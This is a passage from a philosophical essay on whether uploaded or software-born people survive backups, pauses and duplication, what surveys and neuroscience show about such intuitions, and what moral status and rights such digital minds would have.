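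*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a language model's conversational partner with a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines around the world maintain the cart, but it is a real thing that lasts while you shop. This is a good reason to think that software objects can outlast particular machines, but a weaker reason to think that people can. If the shop lost your cart and rebuilt it from yesterday's record, nobody would care whether it was the same cart, but if Ben were rebuilt that way, he might care a great deal whether he was the same man.

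### A backup at noon

Suppose Ben's operators save his complete state at noon on Saturday. He keeps running and spends the afternoon with his father, who tells him for the first time why the family left the coast. At 18:00 a fault develops, and the operators delete the running program. Ten minutes later they start the copy they saved at noon. The man who wakes remembers nothing of the afternoon. Did somebody die at 18:00, or has Ben lost six hours of memory?

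The restored Ben is extremely similar to the man who existed at 17:59, but none of his mental states came from that man. Both men's mental states came from Ben at noon, so this is a case of branching in which Ben at noon had two successors and the second started late. The man who was talking to his father at 17:59 had no successor.

McKenzie and colleagues describe a dispute about such cases among people who think that emulation could revive the dead. Some of them, including Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley, hold that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person and that ending it is a death. On this view, somebody died at 18:00 and his father is right to grieve, but Ben as he was at noon has continued in the restored man, as branching identity allows. Hayworth holds that identity consists mainly in memories, so it may be acceptable in some circumstances to create and delete branches,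 provided that the memories persist. On his view, Ben has lost six hours, which is about 0.002 per cent of his life if he is 34.

Hayworth supports this by distinguishing two senses of "self". The *point-of-view self* is what a person is experiencing at a given moment, and the *memory self* is everything the person's brain has learned. He argues that the first contains very little and is not distinctive, since his experience of being happy is more like his friend John's than like his own experience of being sad. It is also a poor guide to what the rest of the mind contains. If a stroke destroyed his ability to understand speech while he was hiking alone, he might not notice until he got home and his wife spoke to him. Clive Wearing, whose brain damage left him unable to recall his past or form new memories of events, filled notebooks with claims that he had just become conscious for the first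 time, yet he could seem normal while playing the piano. If the memory self is what sets people apart, then nearly all of Ben came back at 18:10.

Hayworth thinks our resistance to this conclusion is illogical, and uses a story to show it. A researcher tells John he will make an exact copy of him and then jab one of the two men with a pin. John says beforehand that it doesn't matter which. After the copying, the researcher announces he will jab John A in ten minutes. John A is afraid and John B is relieved. Hayworth says they have no physical basis for reacting differently, since the differences between them are trivial.

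But there is a physical basis. After the copying, John A's present thoughts and feelings will help to cause what John A thinks and feels in ten minutes, but will hardly affect John B. Before it, John had the same relation to both future men. He changed his answer because the situation had changed. At noon, Ben can be glad that there is a backup. At 17:59, if the operators tell him not to worry because they have one, he can fairly reply that his thoughts since lunch won't affect the restored man, except through something like a note, which he could leave for anybody.

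A defender of Hayworth can compare Ben's afternoon with an hour that someone forgets. A sedated patient may chat with the nurse and remember none of it the next day, but hardly anyone thinks the chatting patient died. Someone who thinks Ben's deletion is a death has to explain the difference. She can say that the patient's brain kept working throughout, but then continuing hardware or activity matters as well as memory. Or she can say that the patient's mood and habits probably carried over even though the memory didn't, whereas nothing of Ben's afternoon did. The second answer fits the psychological view better, but it makes the difference between dying and forgetting rather small.

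The length of the branch also matters. Suppose the saved copy dates from Ben's tenth birthday, and the operators delete the man of 34 and start the boy. It would be absurd to tell his friends that he has only lost twenty-four years. Hayworth accepts that two copies gradually grow apart, and says there is no real answer to when they become separate people. If every branch counts as a person from its first instant, there is a definite answer, but then a copy that ran for one second was a person who died. Wiley and Koene suggest that identity might come in degrees even though survival is all or nothing. For example, we don't say that a patient who has lost half her brain to surgery has half survived. On this view, we could say exactly how much of the psychology of the man at 17:59 exists at 18:10, but we would still have to decide whether that man is alive.

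The material view gives a different result again. If Ben is a computer and the operators restart him on the same one, he has lost six hours, much as he might after a blow to the head. If they restart him on another computer, the man who wakes is somebody else. It is odd for Ben's identity to depend on which computer they use, since the restored man would have the same memories and the same missing afternoon in either case.

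The operators could avoid most of this by saving Ben again just before they delete him. If that is impossible, they might find a way to add the afternoon to the restored man's memories. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) describes a similar possibility for a simulated character who is the avatar of a player outside the simulation. When the simulation ends, the avatar's experiences merge with the player's memories, as a dream merges with waking life. If Ben's afternoon could be merged this way, the restored man would remember what his father said, and the 17:59 man would have a successor.

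The dispute is the same for the upload and for Cal as for Ben, although the proportions differ. Six hours is about 3.6 per cent of the time Cal has existed. If his makers had only the file they started him from, restoring it would erase all his real memories and leave only the invented ones.

### Pausing and moving

If the operators stop Ben at noon and restart him on Monday in exactly the same state, he doesn't branch and loses no memories. Hayworth points out that surgeons already do something similar. To reach some brain aneurysms, they cool the patient to about 10°C and stop the heart for up to an hour, during which neurons no longer communicate. Hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to live normally. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) concludes instead that the patient never wakes from this surgery and that someone else wakes with the same memories. The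 patients' reports can't settle this, just as an upload's conviction that it is Ada can't settle whether it is. But they do show that memory and character can survive a complete stop, which is all the psychological view requires.

The view that a complete stop is fatal is especially hard to apply to software. An ordinary computer runs many programs by switching rapidly between them, so each one is stopped much of the time. If any complete stop ends a subject, Ben may have died several times while speaking a single word. A defender could say that only long stops are fatal, but Ben's next state follows from his last one in the same way whether the gap was ten milliseconds or ten years. The long gap is worse for him because of what he misses, such as his parents growing old. Or the defender could conclude that no lasting subject can run on such a computer, which would rule out Ben, Cal and the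 upload alike.

Moving Ben to another machine normally means copying his state and deleting the old version. If the operators pause him, copy the file, delete the original and then start the new machine, two Bens never run at once and no experience is lost. If they start the new machine a second before stopping the old one, they repeat the noon case with one second in place of six hours. For those who count every branch as a person, whether anyone dies depends on the order of these steps. On Hayworth's view the order hardly matters, and on Weber's the move is fatal either way. Operators who are unsure should pause him first, since this takes almost no extra effort.

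### Two machines in step

The operators might also run Ben twice on purpose. Suppose identical computers in Leeds and Lyon run the same program, which includes Ben and his whole simulated world. If the machines are deterministic and start in the same state, they will go through the same steps, and both Bens will always have the same thoughts.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends *Duplication*, the view that there would be two streams of experience in such a case, against *Unification*, the view that there would be only one. If Unification were true, there would be no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain, because the copy would add no pain. And if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state already exists somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any new suffering. Unification would also undermine science.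 We trust a reading of 2.7 kelvin for the cosmic background radiation because, if that is the true temperature, far more observers get that reading than get 3.1 by mistake. If identical experiences counted only once, there would be no such majority.

Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a story about two identical brains on an operating table. Surgeons swap small parts between them until all the matter has changed sides. If you were one of the brains, no single swap moved you, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about which brain is which, but that there were two streams of experience throughout.

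He also considers how one stream could become two, using the example of a computer whose copper wires are each split lengthwise. The change comes when someone inserts insulation between the two halves of each wire. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle beforehand changes nothing, and neither does moving the insulated halves apart afterwards. Without the insulation, if the upper half of a wire were blocked, the current would flow through the lower half. With it, each half would carry on independently if the other received a different input.

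This matters for how a cautious company protects Ben against faults. If engineers double every component but join the outputs after each pair, Bostrom's reasoning implies that there is still one stream, because no pair does enough by itself to support an experience. Two independent computers would support two. (Bostrom argues that with unreliable components the number of experiences could even be a fraction.)

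He leaves personal identity aside, and allows that one person might have two identical experiences at once. So we can accept Duplication and still ask what happens to Ben if the operators switch off the machine in Lyon. The machine in Leeds has all of Ben's memories, plans and habits up to that moment, so on Hayworth's view he has lost nothing. On a view that requires later states to come from earlier ones, the Lyon run has no successor, although its exact match in Leeds is still talking to Ben's father. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* describes a similar case, in which someone has ten exact copies in different simulations and nine of the simulations end, and says that whether this counts as survival depends on how one thinks about identity.

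It is harder to believe that somebody dies in Lyon than that somebody died at 18:00 in the noon case. This suggests that the deletion seemed bad partly because the afternoon itself was lost. But the number of runs may still matter. If Ben were in pain, Duplication implies that running both machines would produce twice as much pain, which would be a good reason to switch one off. One can consistently believe this and also believe that switching it off would kill nobody.

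## What surveys and brain science show

Several of the arguments about Ada and Ben depend on what seems natural to say about an imaginary case, such as Shoemaker's transplant or Parfit's teletransporter. Surveys can show how many people share these reactions. Other arguments depend on facts about brains, including whether memories survive when all brain activity stops and whether a scan could capture them. Hospitals and laboratories have produced some evidence on these questions.

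### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed 931 philosophers from 99 departments in 2009. In 2020 it invited 7,685 philosophers to a wider survey, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Both times, PhilPapers asked whether someone survives or dies in a teletransporter that uses new matter. In 2020 it also asked about mind uploading, described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation. The table gives the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned toward each answer.

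| Question and group | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| Teletransporter, 2020, comparable departments | 36.0 | 34.3 | 29.7 |
| Teletransporter, 2020, all respondents | 35.2 | 40.1 | 24.8 |
| Mind uploading, 2020, all respondents who answered | 27.5 | 54.2 | 18.4 |

The first two rows count people who skipped the question as "other", and the last two leave them out. Opinion about the teletransporter barely changed in departments like those in the first survey, where slightly more respondents still chose survival than death. Death was the more common answer only in the wider group.

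About 1,000 philosophers answered the question about uploading, many because they had volunteered for extra questions. The volunteers don't seem to have skewed the result, since the figures are much the same among philosophers who were assigned the question at random.

A majority chose death for uploading, but they may not all agree with Olson. Someone who thinks an emulation would have no experiences will say that the patient dies, whatever their own view of identity. When the organisers asked which kinds of thing include conscious members, 39 per cent included future AI systems and 27 per cent ruled them out. The teletransporter raises little doubt about consciousness, because the traveller who steps out on Mars has an ordinary living brain. It is therefore the better test of what philosophers think about identity, and they are much more evenly divided about it.

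Answers to the two questions also tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This fits Walker's claim that uploading raises much the same problem of identity as bodily transfer. Nearly 44 per cent of the philosophers favoured a psychological view of personal identity, a larger share than thought the traveller survives. Presumably some of them hold a view like Parfit's Narrow version, on which survival requires the right brain as well as the right memories.

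### People who might be uploaded

Biostasis is the preservation of people after legal death in the hope that someone can later revive them. Whether an emulation would be the same person is a practical question for those who work in it. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 practitioners to answer a questionnaire, and 22 did. Asked to imagine the best possible emulation of themselves, thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would revive them and continue their experience, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not.

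Of the 22 respondents, 16 leaned toward survival, a much higher proportion than among philosophers. But the sample is so small that if two people changed their minds, the result would move by nine percentage points. The respondents were speakers at a biostasis conference and the researchers' own contacts, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that such people have financial and personal reasons for optimism. They also mention a survey of cryonicists, about half of whom felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. A follower of Parfit could agree with that while denying that the emulation would be numerically identical to anyone.

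One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, and that an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would wake up distressed. That is a fair prediction about what uploads will say, but like the conviction of Ada's upload, it has no bearing on whether they are right.

### Why approval is a different question

Psychologists have more often studied whether people approve of uploading. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave 1,007 English speakers a story about a researcher who injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his nerve cells one by one and then copy his brain's functions onto a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Readers rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, nine statements about his decision, such as that he acted in a morally correct way or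 that the decision was appalling.

Average approval was 4.58 among people who thought the conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. Approval was also lower among people who felt strongly that their lives mattered in the universe, but that correlation was weak (−0.19). The analysis was exploratory and can't show that either belief causes disapproval.

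These results don't show whether the readers thought that the researcher had survived. A reader could think that he had killed himself but had a right to, or that he had survived by doing something repugnant. The people who approved least were those who already believed that a person can outlive her body. We might expect them to find survival in a computer easier to believe in than the others did, and perhaps they did but still thought it wrong.

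The story also assumes that the man who wakes up is the man who injected himself. *One—But Not the Same* points out that calling a man "he" throughout a story about his boyhood and old age already describes him as numerically one person. Laakasuo and colleagues' story does this with a scientist and a program. It also combines slow replacement, which Weber thinks the scientist could survive, with copying, which Weber thinks would kill him.

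Laakasuo and colleagues chose a story in which the body dies so that nobody would think there were two copies of the same mind. That was sensible in a study of approval, but it means the results can't help with the Leeds and Lyon uploads.

### Dividing $100,000 between two successors

Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, studied identity more directly by asking 704 Americans to imagine that an accident during space travel would turn each of them into two people. Five things about the traveller would be divided between the two: body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. The successor who didn't get one of these would get a random stranger's instead. Each participant saw one of the 32 possible divisions. In the scenario, the participant had to divide $100,000 of compensation between the successors before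 the accident happened.

People gave more to a successor who had their memories or their psychology, while body, friends and possessions made no significant difference. But the most common choice was an equal split, and many participants said they were trying to be fair. In a second study, Woike and colleagues therefore asked 821 people to give an inheritance to just one successor. Having the original's memories multiplied a successor's odds of inheriting by about 9.5, psychology by 3.7, body by 1.6 and friends by 1.5. Possessions again had no significant effect.

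These weights imply that a successor with only the original's memories would inherit about 46 per cent of the time against a rival with everything else. A successor with both the memories and the psychology would inherit about 76 per cent of the time. Locke expected everyone to accept that the prince goes where his memories go, and most of these participants seem roughly to agree with him.

However, participants were not choosing between Parfit's view and Olson's, because the story didn't say whose brain either successor had or how the memories got there. "Your exact body" could mean the same flesh or flesh that looked the same. A participant who gave the inheritance to the successor with her memories might have been assuming that her brain had gone with them, as people naturally do when they think about Shoemaker's transplant. The results count against the idea that ordinary people identify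 themselves with their faces and limbs, but they leave open whether people think a scanner could move someone across a room.

On average, participants in the first study tended to agree that they had survived the accident but to deny that they were the same person as before. This looks like Parfit's view that a person can survive without remaining the same person. But they may have meant "not the same person" only in the everyday sense, that they expected to be very different after losing so much to a stranger. They also thought that memory, psychology and the rest were about as important for identity as for survival, so they may not have been distinguishing the two.

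Woike and colleagues based their design on Nozick's closest-continuer theory. Nozick thought that there is no single correct way to weigh memory against body, and that each person's own weighting helps determine who she is. If he was right, Ada's weighting would matter to whether she survives a scan, but the average weighting of 821 other people would not.

### One person in two places

Most philosophers think one person can't be in two places at once. Weaver and Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* reports a series of studies in which ordinary people consistently judged that the same person was in two places at the same time, for instance after a transporter accident duplicated a traveller. Some of Woike and colleagues' participants also identified with both successors, though most did not. Identifying with both was more common when memory had gone to one successor and personality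 to the other.

*Is personal identity intransitive?* reports nearly the opposite. When there was any reason to favour one successor, most participants chose that one, and they switched if the other became the stronger candidate, much as the closest-continuer theory recommends. Even with two identical successors, fewer people said that both were the original once they understood what their answers would commit them to in practice. Participants also reported that they couldn't imagine having two perspectives at once. (Defenders of branching needn't worry about that last result, since nobody in Leeds or Lyon would have two perspectives either.)

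Even if Weaver and Turri are right about what people say, Ada can't be numerically identical to two different uploads. People who say she is in both places may mean that her life continues in both, or that both uploads are the same type of person, as Walker would put it. This would give some support to philosophers who think we ordinarily care about continuing rather than strict identity.

Judgements about imaginary cases would be poor evidence even about our own concepts if irrelevant details could easily sway them. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* defends such judgements against this worry, reporting experiments that found no sign that people judged inconsistently from case to case or that irrelevant factors affected their judgements. But relevant factors didn't affect them either, and the best explanation offered is that people require very little for a person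 to survive. If so, a judgement that someone survives gives little support to any particular theory of what survival takes.

How much such judgements can prove depends on what sort of fact identity is. If conventions partly determine who survives, as Braddon-Mitchell and Miller believe, then a survey is evidence about those conventions and so about survival. But if Ada is an animal, she is one even if every respondent disagrees. Similarly, a poll finding that most people call whales fish would be evidence of how they use the word "fish", not of what whales are.

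### When brain activity stops

A destructive scan would interrupt all the activity in Ada's brain. Someone who thinks a person survives only if their stream of consciousness is unbroken would think the scan kills her, regardless of any questions about copying.

Patients who recover from the cold surgery that Hayworth describes are the best test of that requirement. At such temperatures an electroencephalogram, which records electrical activity through the scalp, is flat. Some faint activity might continue undetected, but there is no reason to think that a deeply anaesthetised and nearly frozen patient has a stream of *experience*. If there is none, a defender of the requirement has to say that somebody new wakes up, but few people who need the operation would refuse it for that reason.

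The cooled patient does little to help the case for scanning, though. Her brain stays in her head and is made of the same matter as before, so Olson, Weber and the animalists can all agree that she survives. Her brain also continues to exist while it is cold, so her case isn't an example of the gap in existence that Corabi and Schneider think impossible.

If her memory returned after her brain activity had stopped, it can't have consisted of that activity. Something that lasted through the cold must have stored it, and a scanner might be able to record that.

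### Whether a scan could capture memory

Many neuroscientists think that long-term memory lies mainly in which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. McKenzie and colleagues asked their practitioners whether they agreed that these connections matter more than molecular details. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 11 agreed, 6 strongly agreed, 3 were neutral or unsure, and 1 disagreed. The respondents were already committed to preservation, so the survey doesn't show what neuroscientists in general think.

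The survey also asked the practitioners what would make them more than 95 per cent confident that a preserved brain still held most of a person's long-term memories and whatever else is critical to that person's identity. Seventeen would accept proof that the connections between neurons could still be traced. Four said that none of the proposed measurements would be enough. One first wanted experiments showing that memories in mammals survive when the connections do.

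Cold surgery can't settle this, because the cold leaves both the connections and the molecules in place. The answer matters to anyone planning a scan. Critics of Hayworth's proposal to scan preserved brains with an electron microscope object that such a scan would contain no molecular information. If some of Ada's memories depend on molecules that the microscope can't show, the upload would lack those memories or have a modeller's guesses in their place. Other kinds of microscopy may eventually map the molecules too, so the objection applies only to scans made with an electron microscope.

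A little damage might not matter much. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of connections, and the neurons still responded to lines at the same angles as before. So a scan that missed 5 per cent of Ada's connections need not lose 5 per cent of her memories, although nobody knows how far the result applies to memory.

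Some damage may also hide memories without destroying them. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, point to patients with brain disease who have moments of lucidity. If Ada had dementia when she was scanned, and the technicians could repair the fault in the model, her upload might remember things that she no longer could. On the psychological view, it would then have closer links to Ada at 60 than Ada herself had in her last year.

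The same roadmap uses the term *information-theoretic death* for the loss of so much brain structure that even a repaired brain would not be the original person. The term is useful to engineers, but it assumes that a person ceases to exist when the information is lost. An animalist would say that a living patient whose brain has lost all trace of her past is still the same patient, and that Ada can die even if the information about her is preserved.

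### How far emulation has come

The laboratory steps that Zanichelli and colleagues describe have so far been taken only in small animals and parts of larger ones. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. Computer models built from the map can predict some of what happens in the brain when a fly tastes sugar. But the map came from a dead fly whose brain activity nobody had recorded, so the modellers had to assume how its neurons behaved. We may learn a lot about flies from such a model even if it preserves nothing that this particular fly had learned. For the mouse, Laakasuo and colleagues describe the state of the art as a "first draft" of the wiring of the neocortex.

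The practitioners McKenzie and colleagues surveyed nevertheless gave an average probability of 62 per cent that emulation would one day be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025. They gave 53 per cent to rebuilding the brain molecule by molecule and 23 per cent to repairing it in place. These are guesses by the same optimistic group about technology that may be many decades away.

A much better test would be to teach an animal something, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation remembers it. Suppose a mouse is trained to freeze at a certain tone, and its emulation also freezes at the tone while emulations of untrained mice do not. This would be strong evidence that the memory was stored in the brain's structure and that the scan had captured it. If the emulated neurons kept behaving like the originals for long enough, it would also count against Wang's view that no substitute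 can do a neuron's work.

The emulation's freezing would not show whether the mouse had survived. Olson and Parfit could both have predicted it, since they agree that the memory is there and disagree about whose it is. If the laboratory ran the file on two computers, both emulations would freeze, and Lewis could still say that there had been two mice all along. Replacing the mouse with Ada would add her testimony, but she would give the same testimony whichever of these theories was true. Freezing also would not show that the emulation felt afraid, because a system with no experiences might freeze just as promptly.

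## Rights that depend on what a being is now

If an emulated mouse feels afraid, we have a reason not to frighten it, whether or not it is the mouse that went into the scanner. Many of the rights of software people would work the same way. If a technician makes Cal feel that he is burning, it hurts him just as much even though the schooldays he remembers never happened.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adapt a definition of *moral status* from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that there are things we may or may not do to it for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, so we may crush it without concern for the rock itself, though doing so might wrong its owner.

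At least four rights seem to belong to any software person whose mind is like ours. Nobody may torture them, delete them, force them to work, or alter their minds without their consent. Cal has existed for only a week, but deleting him would take away as many future years as deleting Ben would. (Whether deleting one of several branches kills anybody is a separate question.)

Cal's origin makes it harder to tell whether he has really consented. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They add that consent may not be enough, because a maker can design a mind to agree. Cal's makers could have designed him to love gutting fish sixteen hours a day without pay, and he would sincerely agree to do it. Ada's wishes formed over sixty years in which nobody was planning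 to employ her upload, so the upload's agreement is better evidence that the work suits it. Cal has the same right to refuse work, but a careful inspector would look for evidence beyond his agreement.

Writing Cal's original character did not alter anyone without consent, because Cal did not yet exist. For later changes, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of the person examine the results and veto them. That saved state would then be conscious too, so the operators couldn't simply switch it off afterward.

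### Two principles of non-discrimination

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles about moral status. According to the *Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination*, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. Under the *Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination*, the same is true of two beings that differ only in how they came to exist.

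They compare rejecting the first principle to racism, as Bostrom (2001) had already done in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, where he objected to "carbon-chauvinism". They point out that we already accept the second principle for human beings. Hardly anyone thinks that a child has a lower status because her parents used in vitro fertilisation, and even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. Origin can matter indirectly. If something during gestation causes a child to develop without a brain, the child's status may be different, but only because the child has no mind.

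Neither principle applies directly to Ada and her upload, because they differ in both material and origin. We can get from one to the other by imagining a third person, a biological replica that a machine built from Ada's scan:

1. The replica matches Ada in function and experience and differs only in how it came to exist, so it has her status.
2. The upload matches the replica and differs only in what it is made of, so it has the replica's status.
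3. So the upload has Ada's status.

Ben has no original to compare him with, but a biological man could have had exactly his mind. That man would have had full moral status, and the same two steps lead from him to Ben. For Cal, we can imagine a real fisherman who lived through the divorce that Cal seems to remember. When Cal started, his mind worked as the fisherman's would have, and only its history was different. All three therefore have the status of an ordinary adult if software can have the same experiences as a brain, which neither principle guarantees.

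Two beings can have equal status even if someone has special duties to one of them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that parents owe their own child things they don't owe an identical child next door, and that the makers of an artificial mind may likewise have duties to it that nobody else has. Cal's makers might owe him an explanation of his past and help in starting a real life. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* concludes that we would probably owe human-grade AIs more than we owe human strangers, and special duties like these could be one reason.

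### Being human and belonging somewhere

Someone might object that only human beings have full moral status. Whether Ada's upload would then rank above Ben depends on what makes someone human. If being human requires a living human body, neither of them qualifies, but if a humanlike mind is enough, both do, and so does Cal. For the upload to be human and Ben not, the upload's humanity would have to come from Ada. One might say, for instance, that Ada was human, that a change in what someone is made of doesn't stop her from being human, and that the upload is Ada.

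On this view, the technicians would have to settle whether the upload is Ada before they knew whether torturing it was permissible. If survival also requires having only one successor, they could remove the protection of an upload in Leeds by starting another upload of Ada in Lyon, since neither would then be her. It is hard to believe that starting an upload in Lyon could make it permissible to torture somebody in Leeds. The objector could avoid this by saying that any mind copied from a human brain is human, whoever it is. But the file's origin makes no difference to how much torture hurts, so Ben would suffer just as much.

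Philosophers who give weight to being human usually do so to include more beings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention the proposal that a being can qualify for moral status by belonging to a kind that is normally sentient or intelligent. This would cover infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, whose own capacities might not be enough on some accounts. It would not lower the status of Ben, who qualifies by his own capacities. Mary Anne Warren's relational account, as Bostrom and Shulman describe it, would not lower his status either. Warren thinks that certain psychological capacities are sufficient for moral status, and that relationships can raise the status of beings with lesser capacities, such as pets and babies.

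These accounts would matter if a fault at start-up left the upload, Ben and Cal with only the mental capacities of a dog. On Warren's account, the upload might have a higher status than its capacities justify if Ada's husband cared for it, and Ben might too because of his parents, but Cal, who has nobody, would not. Shelly Kagan instead gives weight to what a being could easily have been. He holds that a human being with a severe cognitive disability has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because a very similar process would have produced someone with ordinary faculties. If that applies to software, all three would have a higher status than a dog, whether or not anybody cared for them.

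*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* also allows that social as well as psychological properties can affect a being's status, but says that architecture matters only through its effects on these properties. So a damaged Cal with no friends might have a lower status than a damaged Ben who has some, but because of the missing friendships rather than the hardware.

One could also grant that software people have equal status but claim that we may put our own kind first. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that states already do something similar when they give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. They warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing one another, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. If we may favour others because they share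 our community, this would also apply to software people who work as administrators or assistants, and who may be closer to us than strangers on the other side of the world. Ada's upload might then have a better claim to its neighbours' help than Ben, who lives in a simulation they never visit. But partiality of this sort concerns whom we should help, so although my neighbour has a better claim on my spare room than a foreigner does, I may not torture either of them.

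### The argument that an upload would be conscious

These rights depend largely on consciousness, which Chalmers thinks matters most morally. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he leaves open whether intelligence or planning might give an unconscious system some lesser moral status. But he says that if he had to choose, he would kill an unconscious system rather than a conscious one.

Chalmers argues that an upload would be conscious by asking what would happen to experience during gradual replacement. He assumes that a computer can reproduce how each part of the brain responds to its inputs. Applied to Ada, the argument is:

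1. If devices that do exactly what her neurons did replace them one at a time, Ada behaves at every stage as she would have anyway, and keeps saying that she is conscious.
2. Her experience either disappears suddenly, fades over many replacements, or stays throughout.
3. Sudden disappearance is very unlikely. If replacing one component caused it, we could replace that component in ten or more smaller parts and ask again. Either the experience fades over those parts, or in the end a single neuron, or part of one, makes the difference between a full experience and none.
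4. Fading is also implausible. At some stage Ada might still see but no longer hear, or see only in black and white, while she sincerely believed that nothing had changed.
5. So her experience stays throughout, and the finished system is conscious although it has no neurons.

People can be badly wrong about their own minds, so one might doubt step 4. Hayworth's hiker, however, would discover what his stroke had done as soon as his wife spoke to him, whereas Ada would name every colour correctly, enjoy her paintings as before, and never find out. Her kind of error is much stranger, though that doesn't prove it impossible.

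The conclusion is about how the finished system is organised, so it also applies to an upload made from a scan if the scan preserves that organisation. It applies to Ben too if a human brain could have been organised like his, because someone could in principle have replaced that brain piece by piece and ended up with a system like him.

### What a simulation might leave out

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, rejects the first step. He doubts that a device could do exactly what a neuron does, because small details of timing matter in a brain. He draws on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies flies and thinks that two kinds of brain activity are important for experience. One is the discrete electrical spikes that neurons send to one another. The other is slower electrical rhythms across large regions, which arise as ions move through cell membranes without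 setting off a spike. The rhythms make some spikes more likely and others less, and the spikes alter the rhythms. If a neuron fires slightly later, it may take part in the activity of a different group of cells.

If so, each replacement will change Ada's behaviour a little. She may answer a millisecond later, or move her hand a millimetre further. Since her behaviour changes, Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to think her experience stays the same. It might change slightly at first and then a great deal.

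His other objection is that representing a process differs from having it. A program could store the voltage at every point in Ada's brain as a number and update the numbers very quickly, but the computer would not contain the rhythms that the numbers describe. If experience depends on those rhythms, a program that only calculates them would not produce it.

Chalmers answers the point about timing by appealing to noise. Any neuron might have fired a tiny fraction of a second later than it did, so a brain can't need perfect timing to behave as human brains do. His argument therefore requires only humanlike behaviour, without large anomalies such as people reporting that their experiences are fading. He also argues that a computer does more than represent the brain's dynamics, because its parts really do affect one another, in patterns that match those among the neurons at some level of abstraction.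 He thinks the real disagreement is about which level matters.

The appeal to noise is a good answer to worries about milliseconds, but it shows only that a brain tolerates small variations in its rhythms. The brain might still need to have those rhythms. Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, replies that his target was the reasons people give for thinking that material doesn't matter, including Chalmers's own appeals to perfect simulation. He puts the chance that simulations with roughly humanlike experience are possible at 10 per cent. Chalmers puts the chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible at 50 per cent or more.

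If Godfrey-Smith is right, Ada's upload is no better off than Ben or Cal, since all three are programs. Someone with artificial neurons inside her skull might be better off. Engineers could perhaps build those neurons to produce the same electrical rhythms as living cells, and she would then have the physical process that a program only simulates.

Even a 10 per cent chance of consciousness is a reason for care. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he thinks that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse expresses the same cruel impulse. Suppose a company wants to run a painful experiment on 1,000 software people, each with a 10 per cent chance of being conscious. The expected number of victims is 100. But if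 they all have the same design, either all of them are conscious or none are, so the company is taking a 10 per cent chance of torturing 1,000 people.

### Origin as evidence

Under the two principles, a being's origin doesn't affect its status, but it may still affect what we know about the being. Chalmers begins his argument with a simulation of his own brain because this lets us start from "the one case that we know is conscious" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith). An upload has the same advantage. Ada was conscious, and if the scan was good, the program has whatever organisation made her so, even if we don't know which features of her brain were responsible.

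A mind that began as software may not be a copy of any brain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that we rarely doubt that other people are conscious, partly because they behave like us and partly because their brains are built like ours. An artificial mind might behave like us but be built quite differently.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the right organisation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the material, and that otherwise no program is conscious. She is certain that the upload has the right organisation but only 60 per cent confident that Ben does. She should then give the upload a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and Ben a 30 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.6). The difference comes entirely from her ignorance of how Ben works. If his makers simulated the growth of a human brain from invented genes, and she finds the same kinds of cells and connections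 in their work as in Ada's brain, Ben's chance rises to 50 per cent as well. If his makers only trained a system to talk as a person would, like the model trained on a diary, his reports of pain would be much weaker evidence that he feels it.

The official may therefore have a reason to investigate Ben's case for longer, but she has no reason to assume in the meantime that he feels nothing. If he is conscious, the delay harms him as much as it would harm the upload. Once she knows how his mind works, she learns nothing more about whether he can suffer by asking whether it came from a particular human brain.

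### Lives that are cheap to copy

Some rights can be extended to any number of people without anyone having to give something up. If Ben makes a thousand copies of himself, for example, all of them can be free from torture. Other rights are harder to extend to everyone because they involve a share of something limited, such as money, electricity or political power. Even the right not to be deleted can become one of these, since a program needs hardware to run.

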